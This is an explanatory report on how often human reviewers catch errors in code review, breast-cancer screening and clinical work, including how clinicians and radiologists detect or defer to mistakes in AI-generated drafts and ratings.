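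Participants in a vigilance experiment know exactly what signal to look for, such as a double jump of a clock hand, and can recognize it if they are watching. Their misses therefore depend mostly on attention and willingness to report. A code reviewer can also miss a flaw while looking straight at it, because they don't know that it is a flaw.

The reviewers' explanations suggest that both kinds of miss occur. Reviewers without special instructions who missed the logged password most often said they had been concentrating on other things, such as readability. Those who missed MD5 most often said they lacked the knowledge. Telling reviewers to look for security problems helps with attention but not with lack of knowledge, which was still the main reason instructed reviewers gave for missing MD5. Reviewers gave these reasons after seeing the answer, so the reasons may not be entirely accurate.

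Reviewers who spent longer on the code, or had fewer interruptions, were more likely to find the logged password, but not reliably more likely to find MD5. This is probably because a reviewer has to follow the password through the code to the log file to find the first flaw, but only has to recognize the name MD5 as a problem to find the second.

An earlier experiment by Braz and other colleagues, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), tested what happens when people know for certain that there is a flaw to find. It gave 146 developers code with one of two flaws, both caused by failing to check user input. One was SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database through an ordinary input field. The other was a failure to check that a quantity was valid. In a first review, 65% of the developers given the SQL injection flaw found it,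 but only 21% of those given the quantity flaw did.

The researchers then told the 80 people who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, and asked them to look again. Only 20 found it. Some of the other 60 may not have tried very hard, since they were volunteers whose only reward was a $5 donation to charity. But they had been told the flaw was there, so they can't have missed it because they thought flaws were rare. The same code also contained an ordinary bug, which 70 of the 146 developers had missed the first time. Nobody found it during the second look, so the warning seems to have helped people find only what it mentioned.

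In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code reviews at Microsoft. Developers said their main reason for doing reviews was to find defects, but only about 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. About twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that the hardest part of reviewing is understanding the change and the reasons for it.

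The 14% figure means that a lively discussion on a pull request is poor evidence that reviewers are catching defects in the code. It isn't a detection rate, though, because a team that writes good code will have few defects to comment on.

Code review is therefore only partly a vigilance task. A break may help a reviewer who has started skimming, but it won't help one who doesn't know that MD5 is unsafe or what another part of the system expects from the code.

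### The advice to review a few hundred lines at a time

Developers are often told to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at once, at no more than about 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. This advice comes from a study at Cisco, which Jason Cohen described in *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). The study covered 2,500 reviews by about 50 developers over ten months. SmartBear, which published the book, sold the review software that Cisco's developers were using.

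In the Cisco data, reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when a review was larger or when they went through it faster. The study couldn't measure detection rates, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Reviewers may have missed more defects in these reviews, or the code may have had fewer defects per line. Large changes often include a lot of routine or repetitive code, which may have fewer defects, and reviewers may go faster through code that is simple and correct.

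SmartBear has also claimed that a review within these limits should find 70% to 90% of the defects. The Cisco study can't support that figure because it has no count of the defects that reviewers missed. The professionals in Basili and Selby's study covered fewer than 100 lines an hour, far below SmartBear's speed limit, and still found only half of the faults.

Small reviews are probably a good idea anyway, because small changes are easier to understand. To find out what the size limit should be, researchers would have to plant the same defects in changes of different sizes and randomly assign reviewers to each size.

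### A company that doubled its output

AI tools let developers produce far more code, which someone then has to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that he wanted engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, and by then it labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

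| | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, and approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before.

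A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. Some of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because late in the study the company began letting AI tools review and approve some changes. Even so, people were clearly examining a smaller share of the code.

The usual signs of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged slipped from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. It would be tempting to conclude that reviewers were still catching as many of the defects as before. But the revert rate depends on more than detection:

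share of changes reverted = share with a defect × share of those defects that review misses × share of missed defects that lead to a revert

The revert rate can stay the same even if reviewers start missing twice the share of defects. Suppose 10% of changes have a defect, reviewers miss 40% of these, and a quarter of the missed defects lead to a revert. Developers will then revert 1% of changes. If reviewers start missing 80% but only 5% of changes have a defect, the revert rate is still 1%. It is also 1% if reviewers miss 80% and 10% of changes have a defect, but only one missed defect in eight leads to a revert. Reverts could easily become less common in this way if developers find it quicker to have an AI write a fix than to undo a change that later work depends on. A silent defect also doesn't lead to a revert until somebody notices it.

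The AI reviewers may also have caught some defects that people would once have caught. If so, the whole process could have kept its detection rate while the human reviewers got worse.

The number of defects that get through review can also grow while the percentage stays the same. In the first example, 4% of changes get through with a defect, or 40 out of every 1,000. When the company makes 3,100 changes in the same time, 124 get through with a defect.

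He and colleagues looked for bug fixes as well as reverts. Within a week of an AI-written change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same project than after other changes. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature, so these developers were apparently just busier. The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular fix repaired the earlier change. They reasonably conclude that there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but that slower or hidden problems remain possible.

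The reviewers at this company didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge. They were as likely to get a human review. Review seems to have become thinner because there was much more to review.

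### Do people review AI-written code less elsewhere?

Studies of other projects can show how often people review AI-written code, but not how many defects they catch, because nobody planted defects in the code. Dissanayake and colleagues planted defects, but their participants were working with a coding agent, not reviewing finished pull requests.

Studies disagree on how often people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Part of the difference may be that the second paper calculates a rate for each project before combining them, which keeps a few enormous projects from dominating the result.

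Some projects merge changes without review, and they seem to choose which ones by risk. These projects merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, compared with 25% of agents' bug fixes. For changes that people wrote, the rate was 8% to 14% for every type of change. Choosing by risk may be a sensible use of reviewers' limited attention, but a faulty test can let later defects through.

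How quickly people merge code is a poor guide to how carefully they review it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human developers' pull requests, but left more comments on those from four of the five agents than on those from humans. The merges may be faster because developers give agents simpler jobs, which need less checking.

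*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate hardly changed over the period. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally, so a few prolific contributors probably accounted for most of the gap.

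The lowest rates were for contributors it calls fleet operators, after the fleets of agents they run. By the end, people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout. But the rate for these contributors was already about 50% in early 2024, before any of the pull requests showed signs of AI, so agents can't fully explain why so much of their code is merged without human review.

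## Does a second reader catch what the first one missed?

In breast screening, the European standard is for two people to examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), while one is the norm in the United States, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Double reading takes a second expert's time, and it is worthwhile only if the second reader catches cancers that the first one missed.

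A second reader is independent if they don't know what the first one decided, and informed if they can find out. If only one reader wants to recall the woman for further tests, the programme's rule may be to recall her anyway, to have the readers or a larger group reach a consensus, or to have a third reader arbitrate. England's programme tells readers to work independently, but only 16 of the 46 English centres in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) had software that hid the first reader's decision from the second. Thirty-three centres settled disagreements by consensus and 13 used a single third reader.

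In medical papers, "sensitivity" means the detection rate, not d'. These papers usually count a cancer as missed if it is diagnosed between two screenings, which makes it an "interval cancer". Some interval cancers were too small to see at the earlier screening or hadn't started growing, so no reader could have caught them.

### Extra cancers and extra recalls

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screenings in the Netherlands in which the second reader didn't know the first reader's decision.

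| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms per cancer found | 3.8 | 6.5 |

The second reader found about 0.8 extra cancers per 1,000 women, a 13% increase over the first reader alone, and caused about 5 extra false alarms per 1,000. The extra recalls were less likely to turn out to be cancer than the first reader's, as we would expect if the first reader had already found the obvious cases. In a Spanish programme, each extra cancer cost about twice as much to find as the average cancer found by a single reader, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*.

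Double reading with arbitration can reduce recalls. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* covers 401,682 women in England. The first reader wanted to recall 9.6% of women at their first screening and 3.9% at later ones, and the second reader's figures were slightly lower. After arbitration, the programme recalled 7.5% and 3.0%. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed the records of 805,206 women at 33 English centres. According to a summary of the study by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, adding a second reader led to more cancers being found and fewer women being recalled.

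Arbitrators can also dismiss a real cancer that one reader spotted. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, looked at 815 disagreements over two years at one unit in Northern Ireland. The consensus meetings recalled 312 of the women, and 40 of those had cancer. The other 503 women avoided further tests, but any who had cancer would not have been diagnosed at that point.

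### How independent are two readers?

Suppose the first reader catches a share d of cancers and so misses 1 − d. If the second reader's misses have nothing to do with the first one's, the second reader also misses a share 1 − d of whatever is left. Both then miss (1 − d)², and the share that at least one of them catches is

detection rate of the pair = 1 − (1 − d)²

If each reader detects a cancer with probability d = 0.7, and their misses are independent, the two together detect 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 of cancers. Out of 100 cancers, the first reader finds 70 and the second finds 21 of the remaining 30.

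A second reader helps less if some cancers are invisible to both readers. Suppose 20 of the 100 cancers don't look suspicious to anyone. A reader who finds 70 must be finding 70 of the 80 visible ones, or 87.5%. The first reader leaves 10 visible cancers, and the second finds about 9 of them. Together they catch about 79% of the cancers, compared with 91% if their misses were independent.

| Cancers invisible to both readers (of 100) | Found by one reader | Found by the pair |
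|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 91 |
| 10 | 70 | 86 |
| 20 | 70 | 79 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |

Real programmes are far from the top row. If readers were independent, the second would increase the number of cancers found by a share 1 − d. The 13% increase in the Dutch data would then mean that each reader catches 87% of cancers and the pair catches 98%. But *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Germany's programme detects only about 70% of cancers, despite double reading.

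An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number*, found that single readers caught 63.9% of cancers and that two readers who settled their disagreements by consensus caught 68.6%. The formula predicts 87% for two readers. Adding a second reader recovered only about one in eight of the cancers that a single reader missed. Part of the shortfall may come from the procedure, because second readers could sometimes see the first reader's opinion and a consensus can overrule a reader who was right. The pairs of inspectors who examined the Boeing 737 also fell short of the formula, but by much less.

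### Reading in opposite orders

A second reader might catch more if the two readers' attention lapsed at different times. In England, both readers normally examine each batch of about 35 women's mammograms in the same order. If detection falls during a batch, both are most likely to miss cancers in the same women. In the 2016 trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help.

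The trial ran for a year at each centre and included 1,194,147 women. The 360 readers, about half of them radiologists, were all qualified to read mammograms for the programme. Just before someone opened a batch, a computer randomly assigned it to the intervention or control group. The two readers went through intervention batches in opposite orders and control batches in the same order. Some control batches were reversed for both readers, so a reader who got a batch in reverse couldn't tell which group it belonged to.

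| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Disagreements between readers didn't increase, although an alert reader should have disagreed more often with a tired one if reordering had worked as planned. Reordering also showed no benefit for the first and last five women in each batch, where the two readers' alertness should have differed most, or in the 16 centres that hid the first reader's decision. Readers departed from the assigned procedure for 13% of women in the intervention group, which could have hidden a small part of any benefit.

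The researchers made the trial large enough to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, and the 95% confidence interval excludes a gain that big, so reordering doesn't help much. But this result is very weak evidence on whether readers get worse during a batch, because reordering would have produced only a tiny gain even if they declined substantially.

Suppose each reader catches 75% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 65% in the second, and that the readers miss cancers independently. The drop of 10 percentage points is the average in Teichner's analysis of vigilance experiments.

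Same order: the pair misses 0.25² = 6.25% in one half and 0.35² = 12.25% in the other, or 9.25% on average.

Opposite orders: the pair misses 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% in both halves.

Reordering therefore raises the pair's detection rate by half a percentage point. About 10 in every 1,000 women in the English programme have a cancer that is found at screening or in the next three years, so reordering would catch one extra cancer per 20,000 women. The smallest gain the trial could reliably detect was ten times as large, or one per 2,000. A gain of that size would require each reader's detection rate to fall by about 30 percentage points between the two halves.

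### Do expert readers get worse during a batch?

The better evidence comes from following individual readers through a batch. In an exploratory analysis of the trial, the odds that the first reader found a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). A decline of more than about 7% is therefore unlikely, whereas a drop from 75% to 65% would be a 13% decline. Meanwhile, the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

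Many readers go through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), the same group, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, followed readers as they assessed up to 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes. Readers sped up from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The number of cancers they found did not change significantly. The researchers think readers became stricter without losing sensitivity (d'). English readers may initially recall women with such slight signs of cancer that a stricter criterion mostly removes false alarms.

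The estimate for cancers found does fall slightly, though. The odds ratio is 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a drop of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% drop to a 3% rise. The study is therefore good evidence against a collapse in detection, but it can't rule out a moderate decline.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found that cancer detection fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 women. The English estimate works out at a fall in detection of about 4% over 100 women, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Both figures may reflect something other than the readers' performance. In Norway, for example, radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

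Even if these small declines are real, they are milder than those in many vigilance experiments. That may be because a mammogram doesn't disappear while the reader's attention lapses, and because readers choose when to take breaks.

### Looking for something else

Two alert readers can still miss the same thing if neither expects it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a study in which Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to find nodules, small lumps that may be cancer, in five lung scans. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

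In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, none of the novices who did the same task noticed the gorilla, so expertise may help a little. The radiologists were searching for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Missing it wasn't a medical error, and a real disease might be harder to miss. But *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that finding one abnormality in an image can make radiologists less likely to notice others.

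If each radiologist has a one-in-six chance of noticing the gorilla, there is a 31% chance that at least one of two radiologists searching independently will notice it. Asking the second one to look for something different might help more, as it helped code reviewers when Braz and colleagues told them to look for security problems. Drew, Vo and Wolfe didn't test different instructions, so this is a guess for radiology.

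### AI as one of the readers

A computer could be a useful second reader if it misses different cancers from a person. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* summarises a 2008 trial that compared two readers with one reader using an older kind of computer aid. Both found about 7 cancers per 1,000 women, but the single reader with the computer recalled more women (3.9% compared with 3.4%).

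The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a newer system on 105,915 women between 2021 and 2022. The AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. In the control group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms without AI.

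The figures for cancers found come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The other figures come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports two years of follow-up on the women.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
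| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so only about one woman in nine got a second reader.

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, just within the 20% increase the trial allowed for AI to count as no worse. Going by the point estimates, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented at most a few tenths of an interval cancer per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers wouldn't have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some may grow too slowly ever to cause harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the detection rate improved for invasive cancers and not for those that hadn't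 spread into surrounding tissue.

The trial can't show which part of the arrangement helped. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that a radiologist would otherwise have overlooked. The scores may also have helped, because radiologists could see which women were more likely to have cancer, and readers miss fewer targets when targets are more common. In Norwegian data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening. If the same held in Sweden, about 5% of the women with a top score had cancer, compared with well under 1% of all women.

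Some evidence suggests that the AI and radiologists tend to miss different cancers. In the Norwegian data, the AI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening. But most women who get a top score are healthy, so a radiologist still has to find any cancer and decide whether to recall the woman. A reader who sees the AI's marks on the screen is also no longer independent of the AI.

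### When each person counts on the other

Two people may also check less carefully because each relies on the other, which psychologists call social loafing. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, cites a 1989 experiment in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

A second reader may add nothing if both people check less carefully because they know someone else is checking. If two people would each catch 70% of errors alone, but each catches only 45% when they know the other is checking, the pair catches 1 − 0.55², or about 70%, the same as one person working alone. In breast screening, second readers who don't know the first reader's decision recall more women and find more cancers than those who do, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. Readers who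 know the first decision may be relying on it.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person prevents automation bias. The details here come from Skitka's NASA report on what appears to be the same experiment. In it, 144 students flew a simple flight simulator, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. A computer announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events, and six times it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

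On average, crews overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Two-person crews did no better than people flying alone on either measure. The events weren't hard to spot. In a companion experiment with students working alone, those without the computer's help overlooked only 0.2 of six such events, while those with it overlooked 2.4.

If one student working alone overlooks 31% of the unannounced events, two independent students should both overlook only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. A comparison of 48 crews of each kind would probably have detected an improvement that large.

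Social loafing is only one possible reason the second person didn't help. Both students were relying on the same computer, so they may have missed the same errors even if neither was counting on the other. The co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to speak up in time.

Warning crews about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6, but the warned crews overlooked just as many unannounced events. Telling crews they must verify every instruction made no reliable difference to either kind of error. In a parallel NASA study, two-person crews of professional pilots made similar errors, but the study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

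## How often do clinicians catch errors made by an AI?

Some doctors now use AI to draft replies to patients, write up consultations or rate mammograms, and then have to decide whether the result is good enough to use. They are trained to do this work themselves, but they rarely have anything as reliable to check the AI against as the gauges Skitka's students had, which were always right.

### Replies to patients

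In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each doctor saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts (22%) contained a factual error or a harmful omission, and the researchers checked whether the doctors' edits fixed these problems.

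Between 5 and 7 of the 20 doctors (25% to 35%) caught each error. Only one doctor fixed all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

The medical reference service epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits. If that range applies to each draft, seven to nine doctors sent it unedited, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in.

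Low prevalence can't explain much of this, because more than one draft in five was wrong. But all 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how often they would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. They may also have taken less care than usual because no real patient was waiting for an answer.

Doctors in real clinics seem less willing to accept the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit them. This doesn't mean they caught the errors, since a doctor could shorten a reply and still leave the wrong dose in it. The drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also mentions superfluous detail as a reason for editing.

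### Notes and reports

The doctors in Biro's study caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether they were omissions or false statements, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, argues that omissions should be harder to catch, because a missing allergy leaves nothing on the page to question. Biro's study used only four flawed drafts, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

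Fox and colleagues did find a large difference between omissions and other errors when AI models checked the notes. They gave the models pairs of notes that differed by a single error, so guessing would identify the flawed note 50% of the time. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was something added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

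In other studies, people caught a larger share of omissions. In *CARE* (2026), Fox and colleagues report that clinicians who read AI-written summaries alongside the original documents found 50.4% of the omissions. Only three clinicians took part, and Fox and colleagues call the figure an optimistic upper bound. They also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The radiologists could detect those omissions from the text itself, for instance when a sentence no longer made sense, whereas a doctor has to remember or look up an allergy to notice that it is missing.

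Radiologists did much better when their only task was to find errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged the errors in a set of radiology reports. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reports.

| Planted errors in the report | Average errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

Using the midpoint of each range, the clinicians logged about 70% to 87% as many errors as the researchers had planted. The true detection rate may be lower, because some of the logged errors may not have been planted. The clinicians raised three false alarms in 32 readings of reports that had no planted errors.

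The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant. Some doctors in Biro's study may likewise have noticed an error but left it because they thought it was harmless, and the study would have counted that as a miss.

*For the record* cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, which probably makes its errors easier to catch than a fluent sentence that names the wrong drug.

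It isn't clear how common errors are in the notes that doctors approve at work. Fox and colleagues ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that write a clinical note from a conversation, and verified at least one failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. By that measure, Biro's 22% was not unrealistically high.

Other counts are lower. In a study by Bergman and colleagues that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught errors in at most about a quarter of the flawed notes. If the clinicians were right, at least about three-quarters of the notes the automated reviewer flagged had no errors.

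### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Radiologists rate mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, which runs from clearly benign to highly suspicious. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggested ratings themselves. The first ten were all right, but 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong.

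| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists weren't just copying the AI's suggestions, which would have scored 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. But copying would have given most of them a better overall score. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 mammograms, while the least experienced radiologists got about 62% right and the most experienced about 71%, combining the two columns.

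Nobody rated the mammograms without AI, a serious gap that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The drop from about 80% to 20% therefore combines the benefit of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one. If the least experienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. The two sets of mammograms may also have differed in difficulty.

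AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that did include reading without AI. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings and heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category.

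Radiologists who saw the AI's altered rating before making their own decision followed it in 36% of cases. The rate was 42% for the least experienced and 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people. Some of this agreement may have been coincidence, because radiologists who work alone also disagree by one category.

In one small study, false AI marks seemed to mislead inexperienced readers but not the most experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people read 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked something harmless as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on ten of the scans, judging by the counts. The inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so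 in 19 of 30 both times.

Wrong advice can mislead people even when they don't think it came from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate however it was labeled.

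### Not looking, or looking and deferring

A clinician can miss an AI's error by skipping part of the examination because the AI seems to have done it, or by examining the evidence properly and then trusting the AI's answer over what they saw. More time might help clinicians who skipped part of the examination, but it would do little for those who looked and then deferred to the AI. We can't tell from Biro's and Dratsch's results how often each happened.

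Comparing readings done with and without AI at least shows how much of the problem comes from the AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten British breast screening readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases with it six weeks later. The AI was a commercial product and its errors were real, but the researchers chose cases so that it was wrong on 28 of the 60 (47%).

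For the 14 cancers the AI had failed to detect, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their miss rate rose from 29% to 61%, so only about half of the misses with AI can be due to the AI.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI failed to detect, the readers' gaze settled on a point less often, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Pesapane's opinion column, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, treats this as the explanation for the lower detection rate. That claim is too strong, because a 6% drop is small next to a fall in detection of nearly half, and it doesn't show whether the readers looked at the cancer.

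The readers may also have become stricter in general about what they marked as suspicious. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, they gave the correct all-clear 39% of the time with AI and only 21% without it. If they had adopted the AI's view, they should have done worse on these cases. One possible reason is that the AI scored its marks out of 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case on which the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Practice may also have helped, since everyone did the unaided round first.

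*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that with AI they spent 5.4 seconds looking at suspicious areas, up from 4.4, and less time on the rest of the breast. They performed at least as well overall with AI, but the result suggests that deferring to an AI can lead people to look less at the areas it hasn't marked, where any cancer it missed would be.

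Researchers can ask people to record their own answer before they see the AI's, which rules out failure to look as the cause of a missed error. Pesapane's team did this for half of the altered ratings. In 34% of these cases, radiologists changed a correct rating to match the AI's wrong one, so they had looked at the mammogram and still followed the AI. In his column, Pesapane advises doctors to form their own reading before opening the AI's. His experiment gives that advice little support, because radiologists followed the AI's mistakes nearly as often when they had rated the mammogram first (34%) as when they hadn't (36%).

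The heatmaps roughly halved both rates, to about 17% and 18%. However, the radiologists had already read every mammogram twice before they saw the heatmaps, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

The harm was smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people interpreting X-rays also answered before they saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points.

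Researchers can also measure what people see separately from what they would do about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next, and the researchers scored the two answers independently. This can reveal trainees who rate an image correctly but still follow the AI's wrong recommendation, an error that looking more carefully would not prevent.

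Both mechanisms probably operate in practice. When trainees in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed a rating after seeing an AI's output, some said that the output had helped them notice something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

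### When the AI is usually right

Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a good mammography system would make.

| Study | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Biro (replies to patients) | 4 of 18 (22%) | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues (mammograms) | 12 of 40 (30%) | No |
| Pesapane (mammograms) | 60 of 200 (30%) | Yes |
| Taib and colleagues (mammograms) | 28 of 60 (47%) | Yes |
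| Brain scans | 10 of 20 (50%) | Yes |

AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team regard their study as a demonstration of how wrong advice affects radiologists, not an estimate of how often it misleads them in real screening. A more accurate AI would mislead doctors about fewer patients. But doctors might catch a smaller share of its errors, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and because they trust a reliable system more.

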